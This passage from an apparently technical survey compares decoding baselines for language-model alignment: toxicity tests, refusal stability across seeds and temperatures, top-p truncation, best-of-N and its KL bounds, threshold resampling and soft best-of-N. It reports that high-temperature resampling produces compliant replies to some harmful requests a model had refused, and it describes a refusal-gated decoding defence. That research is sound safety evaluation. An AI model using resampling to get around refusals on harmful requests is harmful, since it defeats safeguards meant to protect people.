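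PPLM, an early guided decoding method that uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activations during generation, did much better at 17%. But it took 14 seconds per continuation, against 0.2 for ordinary GPT-2, so it was sampled only 10 times per prompt rather than 25. The highest of 10 scores tends to be lower than the highest of 25. If every prompt gave GPT-2 the same 2.6% chance of a toxic continuation, 25 draws would produce at least one 48% of the time, and 10 draws 23%. Prompts differ, so GPT-2's figure with 10 draws would lie between 23% and 48%, and the comparison probably overstates PPLM's advantage.

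The classifier is another weak point. On 100 GPT-2 continuations, its scores correlated at 0.65 with the researchers' own judgements, and such classifiers tend to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity. Even so, *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), which proposes a newer way of controlling generation, still uses the protocol's p = 0.9, 25 continuations per prompt and 0.5 threshold.

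### Refusals across seeds and temperatures

Researchers can test whether a model's learned refusals depend on chance. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four open models 876 undisguised harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws) at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose label changed between seeds at a fixed temperature.

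| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Labels changed even at a temperature of 0, where greedy decoding should give the same reply every time. Small rounding differences on graphics processors can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely, and the judge was also sometimes inconsistent.

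When a label changed, the model had often given a hedged answer instead of refusing. Averaged across the models, 24.9% of requests had mixed labels over all 20 replies, but this fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as refusal. Instability also varied widely by topic. Among requests for copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 replies shared a label, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were.

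More randomness didn't make the models more compliant overall. The rate of full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at a temperature of 1.0, possibly because some replies had become too incoherent to be useful. But more randomness did make a single test less reliable. For Llama 3.1 8B, one reply matched the majority label of five 98.7% of the time with greedy decoding and 90.3% of the time at a temperature of 1.0. An experimenter who samples one baseline reply per prompt could therefore mistake random variation for a safety gain.

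Larsen switched top-p off, so these results concern temperature and seed. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, combined truncation with much higher temperatures. For each of seven models, they took the prompts it refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten replies to each prompt. At a temperature of 2.0, 91.9% of sampled replies were still coherent refusals on average, ranging from 84.0% to 97.9% across models. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts had at least one coherent reply among the ten that was not a refusal.

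Truncation keeps text coherent at high temperatures, but it doesn't restore refusals, because a fluent compliant opening survives truncation as easily as a fluent refusal does. Howard and colleagues therefore add a separate check. Their method decodes a few tokens greedily and continues if they match a known refusal opening. Otherwise, it discards them and samples normally. This raised the average share of refusals preserved to 98.3%. The method uses no reward model, and it can only preserve refusals that greedy decoding would have produced.

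There is less direct evidence on p. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that harmful replies became more common as temperature, p or k rose, with temperature having the largest effect. *Code Red!* (2025) searched for the values of temperature, p, k and a repetition penalty that gave the most harmful answers to programming requests. The settings made little difference in any of ten models, and temperature again mattered most. The search took only ten steps over four settings, so it could have missed a narrow range of settings that produces more harmful answers. Still, the two-token example gives reason to expect a modest effect of p, because moving p from 0.9 to 0.95 changes that choice only if the leading token's probability lies between those two values.

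### The human words that top-p removes

The removal of good but unlikely tokens is easier to measure, because people have already written text that contains them. Garcés Arias and colleagues took 5,261 passages of fiction, news and encyclopedia articles and checked, token by token, whether each of five models, given the preceding text, could have produced the writer's next token under a given truncation rule. The rates below are averages over the five models.

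| Rule | Human tokens excluded |
|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.6 | 28.7% |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 15.6% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8.0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 3.9% |
| Top-p, p = 0.99 | 0.8% |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.1% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% |

If the exclusions were independent, the chance that top-p would exclude no tokens from a 100-token human passage would be about 1 in 4,200 at 0.9 and about 1 in 50 at 0.95. The true chances are probably higher because the exclusions aren't independent, since a passage full of technical terms will lose many tokens and a plain one few. Even so, most long human passages would contain at least one token that top-p at 0.9 excludes.

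The exclusion rate is close to the amount of probability that truncation removes. That makes sense, because if the model's tail holds 8% of the probability and the model is roughly right about what people write, people will choose from the tail about 8% of the time. So exclusions can occur even without errors in the model, because many continuations are acceptable and the rule keeps only some of them.

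Truncation also excludes some kinds of words more often than others. In a separate test on three sizes of GPT-2 with top-k set to 10, 42.4% of the tokens in content words fell outside the top 10, compared with 12.0% of those in function words such as "the" and "of". The exact figures may differ for top-p, but writers usually have the most options when choosing specific nouns and verbs.

Some sampling rules keep about as many human-written tokens as top-p with fewer candidates. Epsilon sampling, for example, keeps every token above a fixed probability. With a threshold of 0.0003, it excluded 4.2% of human-written tokens and kept an average of 91 candidates, while top-p at 0.95 excluded 4.7% in the same analysis and kept an average of 211. Both retained 96% of the probability. Neither rule can separate rare words that fit from rare words that don't, because both use only probability.

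Garcés Arias and colleagues measured whether the tokens people chose remain possible under sampling. They didn't test whether keeping those tokens improves replies, and a token that a person wrote isn't necessarily one that a good assistant should use. For alignment, their results mean that the sampling rule may exclude from the baseline an unusual but excellent answer that the model could otherwise have written.

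### The same baseline on different models

A pretrained model has only learned to continue text, so top-p sampling produces a plausible continuation of whatever the prompt looks like. The GPT-2 results come from this kind of model, and a method that reduces toxicity there adds restraint that the model never learned. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good answers, so the baseline reflects those examples, including any refusals. Preference tuning also trains the model on comparisons between replies. The baseline for a preference-tuned model uses no reward during decoding, but a reward may already have shaped the model's probabilities, so a decoding-time method that applies a similar reward may have less left to improve.

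Larsen's models, all tuned, refused between 78.5% and 92.5% of the time even with top-p switched off. Tuning also leaves top-p with less to do. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compared pretrained Llama models with their tuned versions by a measure they call the branching factor. It is the exponential of the average entropy per token, where entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

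$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N} H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\right)$$

The branching factor is exp(H/N), where H is the entropy of the whole reply in nats and N is the number of tokens. A branching factor of 12 is equivalent to a fair choice among 12 tokens at each step, and a factor of 1.2 to a choice between two tokens with probabilities of about 95% and 5%. Yang and colleagues sampled at p = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, and found that tuning lowered the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a reply. A tuned model has few plausible tokens left for top-p to remove, which fits the small effects on accuracy that La Rosa found in robust models. The same value of p can therefore change a pretrained model's behaviour substantially but its tuned version's only slightly.

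They group instruction tuning and preference tuning together as "aligned", so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. They also found that a short opening in the style of a tuned model, with a word like "Sure", was enough to narrow a pretrained model's later choices. The wording of the prompt can therefore change what an "untuned" baseline measures.

### Default settings

Garcés Arias and colleagues generated their large collection of machine text with a software library's default settings, and warn that those defaults can exclude more tokens than the stated rule does. For example, if the library also applies a top-k limit, a run labelled "top-p 0.95" combines two rules. Larsen avoided this by explicitly disabling both top-p and top-k.

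Researchers have less control over hosted models, which run on the developer's own servers. Garcés Arias and colleagues queried GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude-3-Haiku under the providers' defaults and treated the decoding settings as beyond their control, so they could not separate the effect of alignment training from that of the sampler. A baseline taken from such a service uses the provider's default decoding method, which may not be top-p sampling at any known value of p.

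Default sampling settings can affect the judge as well as the model under test. Larsen used Claude 3.5 Haiku to label replies without setting its temperature, so it ran at the service's default of 1.0. Under greedy decoding, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, but the judge labelled those identical replies inconsistently for nine of the requests. For Llama 3.1, it did so for one of 643.

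## Drawing several replies and keeping one by reward

Best-of-N leaves the drawing of tokens alone and uses a reward model once for each finished reply:

1. Draw N replies to the prompt from the reference model, independently and with the same settings.
2. Score each finished reply with the reward model.
3. Return the reply with the highest score and discard the rest.

This changes how likely each reply is to reach the user, and the change is simple enough to calculate exactly.

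### The distribution of the returned reply

The possible replies to one prompt can be laid out on a line from 0 to 1 in order of reward, with the worst on the left and each reply taking up a length equal to its probability under the reference model. Drawing a reply is the same as picking a point on the line uniformly at random and taking the reply there. Drawing N replies and keeping the best is the same as picking N points and taking the reply at the rightmost one. Beirami and colleagues use this to derive the distribution of the best-of-N reply.

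The rightmost point lies below a position u only if all N points do, and the probability of that is u^N. If a reply's stretch runs from a to b, best-of-N therefore returns it with probability

$$\pi^{(N)}(y \mid x) = b^N - a^N$$

Here b is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and a is the chance that it scores lower. The formula assumes that no two replies have the same reward.

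The table applies it to a model with only three possible replies, using probabilities from an example by Beirami and colleagues.

| Reply | Stretch of the line | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 to 0.3 | 30% | 9% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Fair | 0.3 to 0.9 | 60% | 72% | 64.8% | 18.5% |
| Good | 0.9 to 1 | 10% | 19% | 34.4% | 81.5% |

As N grows, the probability of returning the fair reply rises at first because that reply has a higher reward than the poor one, then falls once N is large enough for most batches to contain the good one.

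Best-of-N can make a reply at most N times as likely as it is under the reference model, because at least one of the N draws has to produce it. If the reference model writes a particular dangerous reply once in a million draws, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million, even if the reward model mistakenly gives it the top score. The same limit applies to rare good replies. Best-of-N would need about 690,000 draws to have an even chance of finding an excellent reply with a probability of one in a million.

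Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every reward leaves the distribution of its replies unchanged. But this also means a lead of 0.01 points, which may be noise, counts as much as a lead of 5.

### Win rate, KL divergence and diminishing returns

The win rate against the reference model follows from a symmetry. Draw N + 1 replies, give N of them to best-of-N and leave the last as the reference model's own reply. Each of the N + 1 is equally likely to be the best, so the lone reply comes out on top with probability 1/(N + 1), and best-of-N wins the rest of the time:

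$$\text{win rate} = \frac{N}{N+1}$$

Ties can only lower this figure, so it is an upper bound. It also takes the selecting reward model as the judge.

For the KL divergence, compare how densely the two procedures cover the line. The reference model covers it evenly, with a density of 1. The rightmost of N points has a density of N u^(N−1), which is the slope of u^N. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between them:

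$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The last step uses the fact that the average of log u for the rightmost point is −1/N.

The next table gives both quantities. The final column shows the expected highest reward if the rewards of single replies follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| N | Win rate (at most) | KL divergence in nats (at most) | Expected highest reward |
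|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 2.34 |
| 256 | 99.6% | 4.55 | 2.83 |

Each row uses four times as many replies as the one above it. Going from one reply to four adds 1.03 standard deviations of reward for three extra replies, while going from 64 to 256 adds 0.49 for 192 extra replies. The win rate levels off even faster because it can't exceed 100%. The KL divergence in this formula keeps rising, by about 1.39 nats with each quadrupling for large N.

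Real rewards need not be normally distributed. The gains from drawing more replies stop sooner if many replies reach the maximum reward, and continue for longer if a few replies score far above the others.

### When the KL formula is too high

For years researchers used log N − (N−1)/N as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues calculated it this way for values of N from 8 to 512 in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound.

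The error comes from treating every point on the line as a different outcome, when all the points in a stretch stand for the same reply. The rightmost of N points tends to fall towards the right-hand end of its stretch, and the formula includes this tendency in the measured change in behaviour, even though it doesn't affect which reply the user sees.

The fair coin from earlier shows how large the error can be. Its divergence can't exceed log 2 (0.693 nats). Best-of-N returns the bad answer only if all N draws are bad, which happens with probability 1/2^N. The exact divergence is log 2 minus the entropy of the returned answer, which is either good or bad.

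| N | Formula (nats) | Exact value for the coin (nats) | Win rate bound | Exact win rate for the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 66.7% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 80.0% | 71.9% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 94.1% | 75.0% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 98.5% | 75.0% |

After 16 draws, best-of-N almost always returns the good answer and further draws change nothing. The formula keeps rising regardless.

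Beirami and colleagues also worked out when the formula is accurate. If no reply has a probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true value by at most

$$2N(N-1)\,\delta$$

If N = 64 and no reply has a probability above δ = 10⁻⁶, the error is at most 0.008 nats. If δ = 10⁻³, the bound is about 8 nats, which is too large to be useful. The formula is safe to use when N²δ is far below 1. A repeated reply among the N candidates is a rough sign that this condition doesn't hold.

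Long replies usually pass this check because the product of hundreds of token probabilities is tiny. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) relies on this when it treats both the KL formula and the win rate of N/(N+1) as exact. Short factual answers are less likely to pass. In tests with Gemma 9B, an instruction-tuned model, Beirami and colleagues found that the KL formula gave results well above the true value at N = 20 for prompts such as a request for the capital of France.

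As N grows, the probability that best-of-N returns the highest-scoring reply approaches 1. If a single draw produces that reply with probability ε, the divergence approaches log(1/ε) and the win rate approaches 1 − ε/2. For ε = 0.1, these limits are 2.3 nats and 95%.

The divergence can approach its limit unevenly as N grows. In one constructed example, the best of five replies had a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four shared the rest equally. The divergence levelled off early, near log 4 (1.4 nats), and stayed there until N reached about 10,000, when the best reply began to appear in the batches, so no smooth formula in N alone could match the curve.

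Beirami and colleagues therefore propose an estimate that also uses ε_N, the probability that the reference model gives to the reply that best-of-N returned. Writing s = 1 − (1 − ε_N)^N for the chance that N draws would include that reply, the estimate is

$$s \log\frac{s}{\varepsilon_N} + (1-s)\left(\log N + (N-1)\log(1-\varepsilon_N) - \frac{N-1}{N}\right)$$

For the coin with N = 4, this gives 0.50 nats, closer to the true value of 0.46 than the old formula's 0.64. They conjecture, without proof, that the estimate's average is never below the true divergence, and tens of thousands of random numerical tests support this. Individual estimates also vary widely when a rare high-scoring reply appears in only some batches.

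The formula can overstate the divergence but not understate it, so published curves of reward against KL divergence that use it may make best-of-N look worse than it is. A guided method whose divergence is measured directly could then seem to beat best-of-N partly because of the formula. The error should be negligible for long replies but could change which method comes out ahead on one-line answers.

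### Redrawing until a reply passes

Threshold resampling sets a minimum score and draws replies until one reaches it, instead of drawing a fixed number. Beirami and colleagues call this rewind-and-repeat.

If a single draw passes with probability q, the procedure needs 1/q draws on average. It returns a random draw from the replies that pass, so each of those becomes 1/q times as likely and every other reply has probability zero. Top-p does the same to tokens at a single step, with probability instead of reward deciding what to keep. The KL divergence has the same form too:

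$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = -\log q$$

The win rate is 1 − q/2. A single reply from the reference model fails the threshold with probability 1 − q and loses. With probability q it passes. Both replies are then random draws from the same set, so each is equally likely to win.

These formulas allow a direct comparison with best-of-16, which has a win rate of 94.1% and a divergence of 1.84 nats.

| Procedure | Average draws | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate |
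|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| Threshold, same KL divergence (q = 0.16) | 6.3 | 1.84 | 92.0% |
| Threshold, same average draws (q = 0.0625) | 16 | 2.77 | 96.9% |

At the same divergence, best-of-N wins more often, because it favours the best replies over the merely good ones while the threshold treats a bare pass and an excellent reply alike. At the same average number of draws, threshold resampling wins more often, because it stops as soon as it has a good enough reply and saves its effort for unlucky runs. Beirami and colleagues reach both conclusions, and suggest that some combination of the two methods might do better than either. (Best-of-N can also come closer to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence by choosing randomly among its candidates, with higher rewards more likely, as *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows.)

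An average of 1/q draws can hide long waits. Suppose only 5% of replies pass. The average is 20 draws, the divergence is 3.00 nats and the win rate is 97.5%. A real system can't wait indefinitely, so its developer might stop it after 20 draws. But the chance that all 20 fail is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If the cap equals the average number of draws, more than a third of requests end without a passing reply. Reducing that share to 1% would require a cap of 90 draws.

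The developer must then decide what to return after 20 failures, such as the highest-scoring failed reply or the last one. Each option's effect on the overall results is easy to calculate if no two replies have the same reward.

| Procedure | Average draws | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold with no cap | 20 | 3.00 | 97.5% |
| Cap of 20, then return the best failure | 12.8 | 2.02 | 95.0% |
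| Cap of 20, then return the last failure | 12.8 | 1.29 | 79.6% |
| Best-of-20 | 20 | 2.05 | 95.2% |

Resampling that returns the highest-scoring reply when every attempt fails nearly matches best-of-20 with about a third fewer draws. Returning the last reply instead ignores the reward model's scores and lowers the win rate by 15 points. A baseline described only as "resampling with at most 20 attempts" could be either method.

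If the threshold is meant to keep out harmful replies, neither choice is satisfactory, because both return a reply that failed the test. Returning a fixed refusal instead would keep the guarantee, but the system would refuse 36% of the time. The KL formula also doesn't cover a refusal written in advance. If the reference model has zero probability of generating that exact text, the KL divergence is infinite.

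The pass rate will also differ between prompts, especially if one threshold applies to all of them, since reward scores on different prompts may not be comparable. Suppose replies pass 50% of the time for half the prompts and 0.1% of the time for the other half. Without a cap on draws, the average is 501 per prompt, nearly all of them spent on the second half. With a cap of 20, almost every prompt in the first half gets a passing reply, but 98% of those in the second half don't. An average score over all prompts would not show this difference, and the prompts left without a passing reply may be the ones that most needed a better one.

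An experimenter rarely knows q for each prompt, but the number of draws gives an estimate of the divergence. If the m-th draw is the first to pass, Beirami and colleagues show that the sum

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \cdots + \frac{1}{m-1}$$

equals −log q on average. (The sum is zero if the first draw passes.) A success on the 20th draw gives 3.55 nats, compared with a true value of 3.00 at q = 0.05. One run is a noisy guide, but the average over many runs is correct. This only works without a cap, or with one so high that it hardly ever applies.

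### Candidates from a top-p sampler

The formulas above describe selection relative to whatever distribution supplies the candidates. If the candidates come from top-p sampling, a reply that contains even one excluded token can't appear, however many candidates are drawn. The problem may be worse for threshold resampling, which never ends if truncation has removed every reply that would pass, because q is then zero.

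Truncation can also help selection. The table uses the six tokens from the earlier example, with probabilities from 0.42 for A down to 0.04 for F, and assumes that the first token decides how good the reply is. It shows the chance that at least one of 16 candidates begins with D, which has a probability of 0.09, or with F.

| Sampling rule | At least one D | At least one F |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 77.9% | 48.0% |
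| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 81.1% | 0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.6 | 0% | 0% |

If D starts the best reply, top-p at 0.9 makes that reply slightly easier to find, because the discarded tokens no longer use up draws. If F starts the best reply, best-of-16 can't find it after top-p removes F, though it would have had nearly an even chance without top-p. Which case is more common depends on how good the unlikely replies are, which varies by task.

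A lower p also makes the candidates more alike. At p = 0.4, all 16 candidates in this example begin with A. The reward model then compares near copies, so drawing 16 replies gives little more to choose from than drawing one. Repeated replies also produce ties, which bring the true win rate of selection below N/(N+1) and its KL divergence below log N − (N−1)/N.

Short replies from tuned models are the most likely to repeat across draws. Yang and colleagues measured branching factors as low as 1.2 at the start of tuned models' replies. At that rate, ten tokens offer about as much variety as an even choice among six replies, so 16 candidates would contain many repeats. A hundred tokens would correspond to a choice among about 80 million replies, so exact repeats would be rare, though many might differ only in wording.

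A baseline that draws one reply therefore needs a different p or temperature from one that draws many. Stiennon and colleagues tried a range of temperatures and values of p for single summaries, found that very low temperatures worked best, and used a temperature of zero for their final human evaluations. At that setting all N candidates would be identical, so they drew candidates for best-of-N at a temperature of 0.7. The N/(N+1) win rate thus compares best-of-N with a single draw at 0.7, which in their case was not the best setting for a single summary. An experimenter who wants to know what the reward model adds should also compare best-of-N with the best single-reply setting.

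Ji and colleagues design a token sampler for drawing several replies. It raises the probability that K draws will cover good alternatives, with a KL penalty to keep it near the model's own distribution. On a set of competition maths problems, at a temperature of 0.9, a 7-billion-parameter maths model's accuracy was 53.0% with ordinary sampling, 56.2% with top-k and 71.6% with their sampler. The method uses no reward model, so these results don't measure the gain for best-of-N, but they suggest that how candidates are drawn can matter a great deal.

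Truncation also adds to the KL divergence. For any reply that top-p can produce, the total change from the untruncated model is the change due to truncation times the change due to selection. The logarithms add, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{total}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{selection}) + \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_t \log Z_t\right]$$

where Z_t is the retained mass at step t and the average is over the replies that best-of-N returns. With best-of-16 and a retained mass of 0.95 at each of 100 steps, selection contributes at most 1.84 nats and truncation contributes 5.1. A paper that reports log N − (N−1)/N has counted only the first part. That is correct if its reference is the top-p sampler, but it would be misleading next to a guided method measured from the untruncated model.

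The two parts can also interact. Each extra token adds a term to the truncation sum, so if the reward model scores long replies higher, the truncation part increases as N grows. This bias is common enough to worry about. Stiennon and colleagues tested their larger reward model on edits that improved a summary by making it shorter. The model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

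### Early results with people as judges

Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N while training models to summarise Reddit posts. They started from a model fine-tuned on summaries written by the posts' authors, drew N summaries, and kept the one that their reward model scored highest. They describe the result as a "mildly optimized policy requiring no training". Training their 6.7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days.

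"Mildly" is accurate in terms of KL divergence. The largest N used, 512, gives 5.2 nats by the usual formula, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning was 14 nats from its starting point. Best-of-N would need more than three million candidates to reach 14 nats, even if the formula were exact.

They used best-of-N for two purposes. Some of the selected summaries went to annotators for comparison, and the results helped to train later reward models. Best-of-N also provided a simple test of which score was worth optimising. One candidate score was ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. As N grew, human preference for the summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, than for those chosen by the reward models. The two sets of summaries came from the same kind of sampling, so the difference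 lay in the scores. (The best-known result from this work, that people preferred a small model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, comes from reinforcement learning and not from best-of-N.)

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, made best-of-N part of their main system. They trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions from a Reddit forum, citing references. The models first learned from human demonstrations. A reward model trained on human comparisons then chose among several complete attempts, each with its own searches. Nakano and colleagues used N = 4 for the 760-million-parameter model, 16 for the 13-billion and 64 for the 175-billion, all at a temperature of 0.8. They chose these values because, for a given amount of computation, some selection was generally worthwhile but too much was not.

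The table shows how often people preferred the largest model's answers.

| Answers | Compared with | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | One answer from the same model | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | One answer from the model before reinforcement learning | 58% |
| Best-of-64 | Answers by the human demonstrators | 56% |
| Best-of-64 | The highest-voted Reddit answers | 69% |

The first row is the cleanest test of selection, because both sides use the same model. If the reward model that selected the answers had also judged them, best-of-64 should have won up to 98.5% of the time, according to the N/(N+1) formula. Human judges preferred it only 68% of the time, so the formula predicts human preferences poorly. Some of that gap reflects errors in the reward model, but people also disagree about which answer is better. Nakano and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another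 only 73% of the time, so even perfect selection would probably have fallen well short of 98.5%.

The Reddit comparison is weaker evidence. Nakano and colleagues removed the references from the model's answers to make them look more like the Reddit replies, but the style still differed. Many of the questions had also received only a few low-effort replies.

Best-of-64 beat reinforcement learning with the same reward model and moved less far from the starting model, with a divergence of at most 3.17 nats compared with about 12 when the reinforcement learning run stopped. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that 64 attempts let the system visit many more websites and judge what it found afterwards. The reward model was also trained mostly on ordinary and best-of-N answers, so it may have been more reliable on those than on answers from reinforcement learning. Combining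 the two methods added little to best-of-64 alone, perhaps because reinforcement learning reduced the variety of the candidates, as a low p would.

They also needed a cheap way to predict the effect of different values of N. Drawing a fresh batch for every estimate would waste most of the answers. They instead drew one pool of K answers and sorted them from lowest to highest by the selecting reward. A second reward model, trained on separate data, then scored each answer. If S_i is the answer in position i and R is the second model's score, the expected result of best-of-N is

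$$\sum_{i=N}^{K} \frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{K}{N}}\, R(S_i)$$

The fraction is the share of possible batches of N answers in which S_i wins. With a pool of four and N = 2, the top answer wins three of the six possible pairs, the second wins two and the third wins one, so their weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The same pool can be used for every N up to K. These estimates predicted human preferences well up to N = 64, but Nakano and colleagues expected them to be too high at larger N, where selection would start to favor answers that the second model also overrates.

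Nakano and colleagues also found that tuning the starting model's temperature and the length of its training on demonstrations was enough to close much of the gap they had first seen between that model and reinforcement learning.

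## The best trade-off between reward and KL divergence, and how near best-of-N comes

Drawing more candidates raises the reward of best-of-N replies but also moves their distribution further from the reference model. Another procedure might reach the same reward with a smaller KL divergence, so to judge best-of-N as a baseline, we need to know the highest average reward any procedure could reach at a given divergence. That maximum is known exactly, assuming the reward is the right one.

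### The tilted distribution

The usual way to state the trade-off is to subtract a penalty from the average reward. For a prompt x and a penalty λ > 0, the aim is to find the distribution over replies π that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually has the same objective. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, one more nat of KL divergence from the reference model is worthwhile only if it adds at least half a point of reward.

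To find the solution, write the reward as λ log e^{r/λ} and combine the two terms into one sum:

$$J(\pi) = -\lambda \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}$$

The denominators don't sum to 1 over all replies, so they are not yet a probability distribution. Dividing them by their sum Z gives one, the tilted distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad J(\pi) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

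In the formula for J, only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so only the tilted distribution maximizes J. Any other procedure falls short of the maximum by λ times its KL divergence from the tilted distribution.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) solves the same problem with a fixed limit on KL divergence instead of a penalty. The solution is again a tilted distribution, with λ chosen so that the divergence equals the limit. Varying λ therefore gives the highest possible reward at each divergence.

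The table applies this to the model with poor, fair and good replies from the previous section, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| Reply | Reference model | λ = 2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (reward 0) | 30% | 19.2% | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Fair (reward 1) | 60% | 63.4% | 61.1% | 43.5% |
| Good (reward 2) | 10% | 17.4% | 27.7% | 53.6% |
| Average reward | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.16 | 1.51 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.69 |

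Each extra point of reward multiplies a reply's odds by e^{1/λ}. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, just as in the Bradley-Terry model. The size of the gaps between rewards matters, unlike in best-of-N. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ.

### Sampling from it exactly

The formula for the tilted distribution is simple, but nobody can compute it for a real model. Z is a sum over every possible reply, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 replies of 100 tokens. Generating the reply one token at a time doesn't avoid the problem. The right probability for the first token depends on the average of e^{r/λ} over everything that could follow it, and the reward model scores only finished replies. (Guided decoding tries to estimate quantities of this kind.)

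Rejection sampling avoids computing Z if the developer knows the highest possible reward, r_max:

1. Draw a reply from the reference model and score it.
2. Accept it with probability e^{(r − r_max)/λ}.
3. If it is rejected, start again.

The probability of drawing and accepting a reply y is proportional to π_ref(y) e^{r/λ}, so the accepted replies follow the tilted distribution exactly. Threshold resampling is a coarser version of this method that accepts each reply with probability either 0 or 1.

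In the three-reply example at λ = 1, the procedure accepts a poor reply 13.5% of the time, a fair one 36.8% of the time and a good one always. The average number of draws is

$$\frac{e^{r_{\max}/\lambda}}{Z}$$

which is 2.8 here. It can be far larger for real rewards. Suppose rewards are roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and never exceed 5. At λ = 1 the procedure then needs 90 draws on average, and at λ = 0.5 it needs about 3,000.

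Most reward models also have no known maximum. If the developer sets r_max to 10 to be safe, the average number of draws at λ = 1 rises from 90 to more than 13,000. If the developer sets it too low, the procedure always accepts replies that score above it, and the best replies appear less often than they should.

### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N fixes the number of draws in advance and accepts a small error instead. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* defines it as drawing N replies from the reference model and returning candidate i with probability

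$$\frac{e^{r_i/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r_j/\lambda}}$$

If three candidates have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and λ = 1, the exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which sum to 11.11, so the selection probabilities are about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Ordinary best-of-3 would always return the third candidate. The reference probabilities don't appear in the formula because they have already determined how often each reply becomes a candidate.

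As λ approaches 0, the procedure becomes ordinary best-of-N. As λ grows, the choice among the candidates becomes uniform, which is the same as drawing one reply from the reference model. For fixed λ, the procedure approaches the tilted distribution as N grows, because the average of the N exponentials approaches Z.

The number of draws needed depends heavily on λ. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the tilted distribution to soft best-of-N is at most

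$$\frac{1}{N} \sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\lambda}\right)$$

With 16 draws, this guarantees a divergence below 0.1 nats for penalties λ down to about 0.5. With 1,000 draws, the same guarantee holds only down to about λ = 0.17, and reaching λ = 0.1 would take 55,000 draws. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also proves that no faster rate is possible in general.

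The same work also bounds the loss in reward. If exact rejection sampling with r_max = 1 would need M + 1 draws on average, soft best-of-N loses at most a fraction M/(M + N) of the tilted distribution's average reward. For example, when rejection sampling needs 20 draws on average, soft best-of-N needs 171 to guarantee a loss of at most 10%. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

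### When best-of-N is close to the optimum

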